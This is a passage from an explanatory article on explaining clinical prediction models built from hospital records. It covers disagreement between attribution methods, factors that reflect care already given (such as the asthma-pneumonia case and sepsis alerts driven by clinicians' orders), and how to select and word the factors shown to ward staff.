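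*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, used the same hospital's data with a different neural network. Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked level of consciousness first across all patients for that network, but left it out of the top five for the network in the other paper. The two top-five lists shared three factors: oxygen saturation, oxygen flow and the number of recorded vital signs.

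Comparing methods on a single model removes this complication. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for records similar to the patient's. The two methods had between one and four of their top five inputs in common, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average overlap was lowest for logistic regression, the simplest model, so using a simple model does not guarantee that the methods will agree.

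When methods disagree, some can still be better than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested six methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They removed the inputs each method ranked as important and measured how far the predicted probability fell, then did the same for the inputs it ranked as unimportant. A good method should produce a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second.

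LIME did worse than highlighting inputs at random in three of nine combinations of model and task. SHAP beat random highlighting in all nine, and Integrated Gradients beat SHAP in seven. A hospital could reasonably drop a method that does worse than random highlighting, even if clinicians like its lists. However, removing inputs for the test can create the same impossible records as marginal SHAP. The test also measures how well a list describes the model, not whether the list would stay the same after retraining.

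### What clinicians made of conflicting lists

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, researchers showed this kind of conflict to seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care in five Australian states and territories. Half had more than 20 years' experience. During interviews, the clinicians looked at a prototype of a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's early warning system.

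The prototype showed two real patients, with three factors per patient from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from Method 1 was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but Method 2 did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. All the predictions were correct.

The conflicts did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the prediction was right, though the study gives no count of how many held this view. Twelve of the 14 described explanations as a prompt to review the patient alongside everything else they knew. Six put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. However, three warned that ambiguous factors could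 cause confusion, and 12 said they trusted a tool more when it fitted their own reasoning.

This tolerance makes sense when the patient is getting worse, because the clinician goes to the bedside and can find the problem there whether the list points to blood pressure or oxygen saturation. But if Mrs Hale has no infection, the list that includes the antibiotic gives her nurse a reason to question the alert, whereas the list that includes the pulse looks like further evidence of sepsis.

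Clinicians don't know whether a prediction is right when the alert appears, and most of the sepsis alerts in the Boston study were false. The interviews show how clinicians feel about conflicting reasons for a true alert, but we can't tell from them whether conflicting reasons would stop clinicians from recognising a false one.

The clinicians also saw both lists together. The researchers think the discrepancies encouraged healthy scepticism, which is plausible, but a live alert usually shows one list, with no sign that another method would have chosen different factors. Checking a list against a clinician's own reasoning is not a safe substitute for comparing methods. One senior doctor preferred Method 2 because it fitted "my ground truth". If that remark was about the first patient, the doctor preferred the list that had missed the trigger. The researchers call for studies in which a plausible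 prediction conflicts with what the clinician expects.

### A checking procedure

A hospital can use past patients' data to measure most of this variation before launch. The review *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends resampling the data, reporting how much each patient's SHAP values vary, and grouping correlated inputs. The steps below apply that advice to a list of three factors.

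1. Collect a few hundred past alerts, both true and false, and save the list that the live system would have shown for each one.
2. Rerun the explanation software five times with different random seeds, without changing the model. If the method is exact, the lists should be identical, and any difference points to a fault in the software.
3. Retrain the model about 20 times on random resamples of the training patients. Discard versions that are clearly less accurate, then explain the saved alerts again. Compare two lists only when both models would have triggered the alert, and count separately the patients whose alert disappeared.
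4. Change one setting at a time, such as the rule for missing values, the time window, the rule for collapsing hours, or the version of SHAP. If a setting changes many lists, write down a clinical or technical reason for the final choice.
5. Count how many of the top three factors each pair of lists shares. Lactate, breathing rate and antibiotic share two factors with lactate, breathing rate and pulse. Report how many patients had three, two, one or no factors in common, because an average can hide the patients whose list changed completely. Two random lists drawn from 66 inputs would share 0.14 factors on average, but two drawn from eight inputs would share 1.1, so the same overlap is less impressive in a small model.
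6. Group related inputs, add up the attributions within each group, and count again. In the kidney example, creatinine and urea together get 3 under every model and both versions of SHAP. If grouping removes most of the disagreement, correlated inputs were probably the main cause. If it doesn't, look again at the results of steps 2 to 4.
7. Set the pass marks before looking at the results. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* required an input to rank in the top ten in at least 90% of 100 resamples, to keep the same direction in at least 85%, and to have a SHAP value that varied by less than 30%. Those marks applied to a ranking across 165 patients, so a hospital needs its own for individual lists.
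8. If the lists fail, consider averaging the attributions over several models. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that the variance falls in proportion to the number of models. The risk score should then come from the same set of models, or the list will explain a different prediction from the one on the screen.
9. Report the results for false alerts separately. If those lists change much more than the lists for true alerts, clinicians should not rely on them to recognise a false alarm.

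## Finding factors that reflect care already given

Mrs Hale's antibiotic is a treatment-confounded factor, which means its link with sepsis reflects the care past patients received as well as how ill they were. The antibiotic made her score too high, but in the best-known example, good care made pneumonia patients in danger look safe.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a US research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods, fitting each to 9,847 patients and testing it on another 4,352. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later explained why the project gave up its most accurate models.

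Those models were neural networks. On one of the project's datasets they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and they were strong candidates for a clinical trial. The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) adapted this method to look for patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The rules were less accurate than the networks, but people could read them. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

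The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If doctors had followed the prediction, they would have sent asthma patients home without the intensive care that had helped them do well.

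The figures below are invented, but they show how this can happen.

| Pneumonia patients | Risk of death with ordinary ward care | Risk of death in intensive care | Share who went to intensive care | Risk of death in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 12% | 6% | 10% | 11.4% |
| With asthma | 20% | 8% | 95% | 8.6% |

Asthma patients are more likely to die than other patients under either kind of care. Their death rate in the records is lower only because nearly all of them went to intensive care. A model has to make its prediction before anyone has chosen the care, so it learns from the death rates in the last column. It gives asthma about −0.3 on the log-odds scale, although the difference under ordinary care is about +0.6. The real project also had to estimate, from records of hospital patients, how those patients would have fared at home.

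The researchers reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural networks must have too. They could repair a network by retraining it without asthma patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabeling every asthma patient as a death, though relabeling would confuse needing care with dying. But they had found the problem only by reading the rules, and they had no way to read the networks for others. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then treat pregnancy as a reason to send someone home. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

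### Editing the additive model

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data from 14,199 patients in the same project, of whom 10.86% had died. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. They fitted a second additive model to predict readmission within 30 days, using 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

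| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Like the earlier models, the additive model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways an expert can edit it. The expert can delete the asthma term, which does not bias the predictions overall because each term averages zero across the training patients, or redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk.

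With the invented figures, and one patient in ten having asthma, deleting the term would give an otherwise average asthma patient an estimated risk of about 11%. That is better than 8.6% but still well below the 20% risk under ordinary care. Redrawing the term could raise the estimate to 20%, but a doctor would have to supply that number.

Removing the asthma pattern may also slightly lower the model's AUROC on the test records, even if it makes the model safer. The test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the pattern helps the model predict who died. A developer who chose models by AUROC alone would then put the pattern back.

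The additive model revealed other suspicious patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because patients with these conditions also receive earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating before editing either term. Predicted risk also jumped at about age 86. They suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but say the jump could also be an artifact of the model.

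Whether such a pattern is an error depends on the decision the model supports. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, and with that care, asthma patients are at lower risk.

### When a clinician's order raises the score

Suppose a doctor sees another patient on Mrs Hale's ward at 2 pm, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and an antibiotic. If the model uses these orders as inputs, the patient's score might jump from 15 to 45 at the next update, and the team would get an alert about sepsis the doctor already suspected. Researchers who check only whether the alert came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis would count it as a success.

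Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this problem in version 1 of the Epic sepsis model, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a clinician had already recognized the illness. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Lactate was the first order in 47% of cases. US quality measures may encourage this, because they reward hospitals for treating sepsis early.

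The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on three sets of predictions. They also built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders.

| Predictions included | Epic AUROC | Epic PPV | Epic sensitivity | Comparison model AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% | Not reported |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% | 0.60 |
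| Before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% | 0.51 |

Before anyone had acted, the Epic model did no better than chance and identified one in five cases. A hospital that saw only the 0.87 would not have known this.

The Epic model's reliance on orders probably explains only part of the drop. The comparison model did not use orders, yet its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the last two rows, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Early prediction is hard for any model, partly because the record contains less data. In sepsis cases, the median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. The scoring method may also have contributed, because Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients treated within hours have fewer scores by then.

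The AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 for predictions made before a blood culture order, which usually means a doctor seriously suspects infection, and 0.61 for predictions made before a fluid order. The smaller drop for fluids is weak evidence that they matter less, because only 29% of sepsis cases had a fluid order.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally". Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports her comment and Epic's reply that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence of benefit to patients. Both could be right, because an alert that follows a doctor's first suspicion might still help if it prompts a busy team to finish what the doctor started. Such an alert can't help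 anyone notice sepsis sooner, though, and the Michigan paper cites a study in which the time to antibiotics did not improve. The Michigan results come from one hospital and the older version of the model, so they don't show how version 2 would do on the same test.

Even a model with no orders among its inputs can lag behind clinicians if the event it is trained to predict comes too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read case summaries based on eight real patients. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis. A model that warned four hours before that point would on average warn three hours after the clinicians recommended treatment. Clinicians may be slower to suspect sepsis on a busy ward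 than when reading a case summary, so the real gap could be smaller.

### Tests that carry a doctor's suspicion

A model that leaves out treatments still reflects clinicians' judgement, because a blood result exists only if somebody ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well the ordering itself predicts three-year survival, using 272 types of laboratory test and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they compared the predictive value of the result with that of its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind.

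White blood cell counts are an example of this effect. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm had higher survival rates even when their counts were abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour suggests a worse prognosis regardless of the result.

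Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 22 of them, an order was associated with better survival, as with the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved on predictions from age, sex and race. The findings were similar for readmission within 30 days.

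Lactate was an exception. Its result predicted survival better than the timing of the test did, although a model that used both did better still. Mrs Hale's lactate of 2.6 therefore probably reflects her physical condition as well as her doctors' concerns.

Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models, each covering one type of test, and their data are from 2005 and 2006. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. Agniel and colleagues argue that ordering patterns are useful information about how sick patients are, not noise to remove. That is true for a researcher or an insurer, but the doctor who ordered the 4 am test because she was worried already has that information.

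*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021) extended this idea with models that used no vital signs or laboratory results, only demographic data, information available at admission and first-day charges for 42.9 million admissions. The AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to published results for models that use the full record. A hospital therefore has reason to ask how much its model adds to what staff had already decided to do, although this result does not prove that full-record models depend on the same information.

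### What the list shows and leaves out

Sometimes a factor list makes the influence of care obvious. Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that most raised the predicted risk for a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission. All six are drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and a treatment for nausea. Together they add about 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. A doctor can see from this list that the patient has cancer and is receiving aggressive treatment, and would not expect stopping the nausea drug to prevent readmission.

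Mrs Hale's antibiotic is visible in the same way, but her nurse still has to know why she received it. Three other situations are harder to detect.

A listed factor may reflect care already given and still look reasonable. In the pneumonia data, patients with no urea result had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors skip the test for people who look well. If a model that uses lactate works the same way, part of the credit for "Lactate 2.6" could come from someone having ordered the test. The nurse may not question it, because a raised lactate makes sense in a patient who might have sepsis.

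The misleading factor may also lower the score. Suppose an invented pneumonia patient starts from log-odds of −2.1, and age adds 0.3, urea 0.4 and breathing rate 0.2, while asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.5, a risk of 18%. If asthma added 0.6 instead, as it should under ordinary care, the total would be −0.6 and the risk 35%. A list of the three factors that raised the 18% score most would show urea, age and breathing rate, but omit asthma, which lowered it. If 18% were below the alert threshold, clinicians would get no alert and no explanation to question.

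Finally, a related input may carry the same effect. The pneumonia data also include chronic lung disease and wheezing, which are common in people with asthma. If developers delete asthma and retrain, the model could attribute part of asthma's apparent protection to either input. Likewise, a sepsis model without antibiotics as an input could learn from the blood culture order that usually comes with them. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves can change when developers remove a correlated input and retrain.

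To spot the problem in any of the three cases, a bedside clinician would need information that isn't on the screen. The developers are better placed to find these problems because they can compare many patients and check when staff entered each order.

### When the score changes the data

Once a hospital acts on a score, the score affects the records that people later use to judge it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 deterioration alerts are for patients who would deteriorate without help, so the PPV is 20%. If the alerts lead to prompt treatment that prevents 80 of those events, the records will show 120 deteriorations and a PPV of 12%, making the tool look worse because it helped patients. If developers retrain the model on these records, it may underestimate the danger of the warning signs, just as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

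Acting on a prediction can also help make it true. Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients a 90% risk of death when only 60 would die with full treatment. If doctors respond by withholding intensive care and 90 die, the score appears accurate. Sepsis alerts can have a milder version of this effect. The US surveillance definition, which Kamran and colleagues included in their own, counts a blood culture and several days of antibiotics as evidence of infection. If a false alert leads to both, a patient whose organ problems have another cause could be recorded as having sepsis. Before that, the new orders could raise the patient's next score and make the first alert look like the start of a trend.

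This problem could have affected the Michigan study, because its scores were able to trigger alerts. The study's researchers expect the effect to be small, since an earlier study at the same hospital left out patient stays where an alert could have appeared and found similar accuracy.

Running a model silently, as the Boston hospitals did with version 2, gives cleaner records, but patients get no benefit in the meantime. After launch, a hospital could withhold alerts at random for some patients and compare the outcomes. Random withholding is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts help, which is also when the comparison is most useful.

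### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to leave out inputs that record a clinician's decisions. The Johns Hopkins sepsis system, for example, does not use antibiotics as an input. The loss of accuracy can be small. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, the Michigan comparison model, which left out orders, had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the Epic model. But before the first order, both models performed close to chance, so removing inputs did not produce an early warning.

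Removal can also be incomplete. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills in the results of tests nobody ordered. The paper acknowledges that the model still has partial access to the pattern of testing, and uses control analyses to measure how much that pattern contributes. A hospital could run a similar control by training a model only on which tests staff ordered and when. If that model is nearly as accurate as the full one, doctors may learn little from the full model that they don't already suspect.

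Removing the antibiotic from the model can also make Mrs Hale's score harder for her nurse to judge. While the antibiotic is on the list, the nurse can see it and discount it. If developers remove it and a related input takes over its effect, the score may still be too high, but the nurse will no longer see the antibiotic listed.

Developers can instead train and test the model only on data from before the first suspicious order. Kamran and colleagues advise model builders to consider this observation period carefully, as well as the inputs. Restricting the data this way leaves fewer, harder cases and a much lower AUROC, which a vendor may be reluctant to publish.

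When clinicians are deciding on a treatment, the most useful number is often the patient's risk without it. Developers can try to estimate this risk by comparing similar treated and untreated patients, or by giving more weight to the rare untreated ones. In the invented table, 50 of every 1,000 asthma patients received ordinary care and 10 of them died, so the 20% risk is based on ten deaths. Doctors probably kept those 50 out of intensive care because they seemed less ill, in which case even 20% is too low for the rest. An adjustment can correct for this only if the record contains the reasons for the doctors' choices. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, there would be no untreated patients to learn from. Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the right data on asthma would be unethical because it would mean denying patients treatment that works.

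Clinicians can also review the whole model before launch. A few doctors could look through the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms of a large model by importance, but then experts may never look at a rare but dangerous one. Reviewers also disagree, as the German doctors did about which graphs to keep. It would help to ask them whether staff could have created or changed a value because they were already worried, which is a narrower question than whether a curve looks right.

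A hospital with a black-box model can fit a readable additive model to the same records and have clinicians review that. This is roughly how the pneumonia researchers came to distrust their neural networks, and it takes little extra work because the data are already prepared. If the additive model shows a suspicious pattern, the developers should check for it in the black box by changing that input and watching the score. Finding no suspicious patterns in the additive model is weaker evidence about the black box, because a more complex model may have learned patterns that the additive one missed.

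## Selecting and wording the factors

Even with reliable attributions, the software ranks dozens of inputs, and the screen has room for only a few lines. Mrs Hale's full ranking might look like this, with points showing how much each input contributes to the difference between her score of 41 and the hospital's average of 5.

| Input | Mrs Hale's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 2.6 mmol/L | +13 |
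| Breathing rate | 24 per minute | +9 |
| Intravenous antibiotic | In the last 24 hours | +8 |
| Pulse | 104 per minute | +7 |
| Time since operation | 1 day | −4 |
| Age | 68 | +2 |
| Temperature | 37.9 °C | +1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | +1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | +1 |
| All other inputs | | −2 |
| **Total** | | **+36** |

Barda and colleagues divide the design of such a display into which units it shows (raw inputs or summaries), how it organises them, how much detail it gives, and what words or pictures it uses. Each choice affects what Mrs Hale's nurse can learn from the same numbers.

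### How many factors, and in what groups

Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians whether they preferred to see the top few factors or all of them, and 30 chose the top few. The model had 55 inputs, and the question did not compare short lists of different lengths, so a hospital can't use the result to choose between three factors and six.

Listing only three factors would separate Mrs Hale's antibiotic from her pulse, although the two could easily swap places. Listing four is safer, because the next factor that raises her score is worth only 2 points. A hospital could therefore set a maximum of five factors and cut the list at the widest gap within that maximum. An extra line, "all other factors: −1", would show that the list is incomplete and how little the omitted factors add up to.

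Grouping saves space and makes the list more stable, as it did for creatinine and urea. Mrs Hale's five vital signs can share one line worth 19 points, which puts them above lactate. But a group with many members can rank first just because it is large, and opposite attributions can cancel out. If the developers put the antibiotic and the time since the operation into a group called "recent treatment", the nurse would see only +4, not the two separate attributions. It makes sense to group inputs that a clinician checks together and to give each treatment its own line.

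### Factors that lower the score

The time since Mrs Hale's operation suggests a harmless explanation for her lactate, but a list of the factors that raised her score most would omit this factor. The same kind of list would have omitted asthma in the pneumonia model.

A hospital could reserve one line for the factor that lowered the score most, with its own label so that nobody mistakes it for another warning. But the line might falsely reassure a nurse whose patient has sepsis.

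### Values, trends and normal ranges

If an explanation lists only "Lactate", the nurse has to go back to the chart for the details. "Lactate 2.6 at 14:10, up from 1.1 at 08:00 (usual upper limit 2.0)" shows the value, when it was measured, the trend and the usual upper limit.

Normal ranges need care because they use a different comparison from attributions. A laboratory's range describes healthy people, whereas Mrs Hale's attributions compare her with the average patient in the hospital, so an abnormal value can still lower her score. In an example from *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), a body mass index of 30.6, in the obese range, slightly lowered a patient's estimated cancer risk compared with an index of 25. A red "abnormal" mark beside a blue "lowered the risk" bar would confuse anyone who did not know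 that the two colours use different comparisons.

### Putting an attribution into words

Rago and colleagues tested whether people understand such explanations better as charts or as text. They used QCancer, a British regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. One set of explanations used SHAP and the other used Occlusion-1, a method similar to the mean replacement described earlier. Occlusion-1 resets one input at a time to the value of a healthy 40-year-old and measures how much the estimated risk changes.

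For a fictional 65-year-old smoker with a 31.9% risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach, the Occlusion-1 text read "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". The text attributed 28.7 percentage points to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite. The wording is easy to follow, but the six listed changes add up to 108 points, more than three times the total risk, because Occlusion-1 double counts in the same way mean replacement does.

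The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half of each group also saw Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half also saw Occlusion-1 text. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation.

| Group | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

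Only the text was reliably better than the SHAP chart for both the public and the students, which suggests that the format mattered more than the method. The results for trust were less consistent. The public favoured the text over the SHAP chart, while the students favoured the Occlusion-1 chart. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP as text because they doubted that they could put it into simple words without misrepresenting it.

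Participants also had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, and both groups picked the SHAP definition about as often as expected from guessing. Yet 86% of the students correctly named the most important factor in at least three of their four cases. People could read the ranking without knowing what the numbers measured, which is a reason to leave the numbers off a bedside list, or at least to explain what they compare.

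The verb can also mislead. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes showing ten clinicians statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". That reads like a drug trial result, but the software only changes the cholesterol value in the record and runs the model again. A statement about Mrs Hale's lactate could mislead in the same way.

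| Wording | What a reader could take it to mean |
|---|---|
| "Cause: lactate 2.6" | Lactate is making her ill |
| "Lowering lactate would reduce her risk" | Treating the number would help |
| "Lactate 2.6 increased her risk" | Either her real risk or the model's estimate went up |
| "Lactate 2.6 raised this score, compared with the average patient here" | The model's estimate went up, relative to a stated group |

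### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules compared

Brown and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of these three forms with clinicians, an online survey of critical care and hospital medicine staff from two US academic health systems. Of the 62 people who started the survey, 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. Twenty-one were nurses and most of the rest were physicians.

The survey had five cases, built from real patients whose predicted risk of deterioration was in the top 5%. The researchers altered some values to raise the risk further, and a clinician on the team checked that the cases looked realistic and high-risk. For each case, participants studied a table of 13 inputs over time and ranked the five that most indicated danger. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each one.

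- The attributions appeared as bars over a line graph of each input, showing which measurements had raised the risk.
- The counterfactual replaced some of the patient's graphs with those of other patients until the predicted risk fell below the top 5%.
- The rule gave conditions under which the prediction would stay high whatever happened to the other inputs. In one example these were lactate above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21% (the level in ordinary air), breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92.

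A reader could mistake the rule for a clinical guideline, although a lactate of 1.4 is normal.

The table gives the average responses during the cases. The first three rows use a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), and the last row is the number of places in the ranking that participants changed.

| | Attributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
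| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the top-five ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on every measure. The differences were statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as case and role, but small, at roughly 0.2 on a four-point span. When participants rated each explanation type in general at the end, only the difference in self-reported influence was still significant. The written comments favored attributions more clearly, with 15 of 24 comments on attributions positive and 15 of 23 on counterfactuals negative.

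Part of the advantage may come from the display. The attribution graphs showed each input's trend, which clinicians often request, while the rule was a line of text. Eighteen of the 39 wanted more than one type of explanation together. Physicians rated explanations as more important after the cases than before, but nurses did not. This may be because nurses more often follow fixed protocols and, as Barda and colleagues found, want information they can act on.

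None of the five cases included a wrong prediction. Every patient looked ill to an expert, so greater trust was the right response. Attributions might have raised trust in a false alert just as much. The count of ranking changes has a similar weakness, because it would also rise if an explanation drew clinicians' attention to the wrong input.

### Factors the team can change

A clinician who accepts a score still has to decide what to do about it. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, cardiologists who saw the reasons for a risk score asked, "Then what should I do?" Twick, Zahavi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* that identifying a patient's risk factors helps clinicians address the modifiable ones. One option is to show only factors that staff can change.

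Readmission is an example of why that is a mistake. Mr Osei, another invented patient, is 81 and about to go home after treatment for heart failure. His predicted risk of readmission within 30 days is 36%, compared with a hospital average of 15%.

| Factor | Points | Can the team change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Four admissions in the past year | +9 | No |
| Age 81 | +5 | No |
| Nine days in hospital | +3 | No |
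| Eleven regular medicines | +2 | Yes |
| No follow-up appointment | +1 | Yes |
| All other inputs | +1 | |

A filtered list would show his medicines and the missing appointment, which together account for 3 of the 21 points. His nurse could reasonably conclude that a medicine review and a phone call would deal with most of the risk. She would also lose her best chance of spotting an error. For example, the four admissions might have been planned infusion visits, which she might recognize at once, but only if the list included them.

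*Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with this problem, which predicts readmission at a hospital in Taiwan from five inputs. The diagnosis group accounted for 84.6% of the model's total feature importance, and one category within it, planned admission or discharge, accounted for 62.5%. In the test year, 74% of the patients in that category returned within 30 days, and many of those returns may have been scheduled. Removing the category and refitting the model lowered its AUROC from 0.816 to 0.726.

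The patient's destination, the input that a discharge nurse could most plausibly influence, accounted for 1.2%. These figures describe the whole model, but showing only changeable factors would leave most of its scores almost unexplained. The hospital has not used the model in care, and Po and colleagues stress that a high predicted risk does not mean a patient would benefit from an intervention.

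A factor is actionable only if the team can change it and the change could improve the outcome. The team can change Mr Osei's eleven medicines, but he takes them because he is ill, and stopping the wrong one could lower his score while making him worse. A helpful change could also raise the score. If staff book follow-up appointments mainly for patients they worry about, patients with appointments may return more often, and the model could learn to associate appointments with higher risk.

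Deterioration models carry a greater danger because the inputs that staff can change fastest are often treatments. In one of Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals, the predicted risk fell when the patient had a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. A nurse can turn down the oxygen in seconds, but that could kill the patient. Similarly, in the heart failure data used by Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, 41% of the patients who died had received norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, compared with 20% of the survivors. Doctors give it to patients in shock, so the link is weak evidence of what would happen if they withheld it.

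A factor that nobody can change may still help a clinician decide what to do. For example, Mr Osei's past admissions are a good reason to ask him why he keeps returning to hospital.

A safer design uses a separate list for each of the two purposes. One shows, unfiltered, what raised the score. The other suggests what to consider, and clinicians write it from guidelines and their knowledge of the condition. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a trial on hospital wards, also favours practical guidance on responding to alerts over SHAP weights, which it considers unhelpful in acute care. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* rates an explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability separately and warns that a combined score means little. For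 example, age could be highly relevant to Mr Osei's risk score but not actionable.

### Readmission programmes in use

In 2018 and 2019, a Mayo Clinic hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, tried pairing risk factors with recommendations. Each morning, a commercial tool produced a report for every high-risk patient, listing the factors behind the risk and recommendations from a set of 26, such as a physiotherapy referral or a pain management plan. Staff put a purple dot beside the patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting.

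Over six months, 8.1% of patients returned within 30 days, compared with 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. The rate at three similar hospitals fell from 9.3% to 8.8%, so the improvement beyond the general trend was 2.8 percentage points. The tool marked 611 of 2,460 stays as high-risk, and the published readmission rates of 34% for those stays and 6.1% for the rest would give an overall rate of about 13%, which is hard to reconcile with 8.1%. The hospital may have counted the groups differently.

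Staff complained that the tool gave the same recommendations for very different patients and that some were inappropriate. The project team thought the tool was most useful for picking out patients for the staff to discuss. Nobody tested the list of factors separately, so we can't tell from the programme whether the list helped.

A programme in Houston for patients with chronic lung disease suggests that a list may not be necessary. *An AI-driven clinical care pathway to reduce 30-day readmission* describes a phone app that took four inputs and returned the patient's risk as a percentile, which staff matched to a care plan. Readmissions fell from 8.6% to 6.2%, a relative drop similar to La Crosse's. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions*, a systematic review, reports a 48% drop in the high-risk group. This was a before-and-after comparison from 2015 to 2020, so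 other changes in care could explain some of the improvement.

### Narratives from language models

Some developers now use a large language model to turn the factors into a paragraph. The information the software gives the model largely determines whether the paragraph explains the risk score or only describes the patient.

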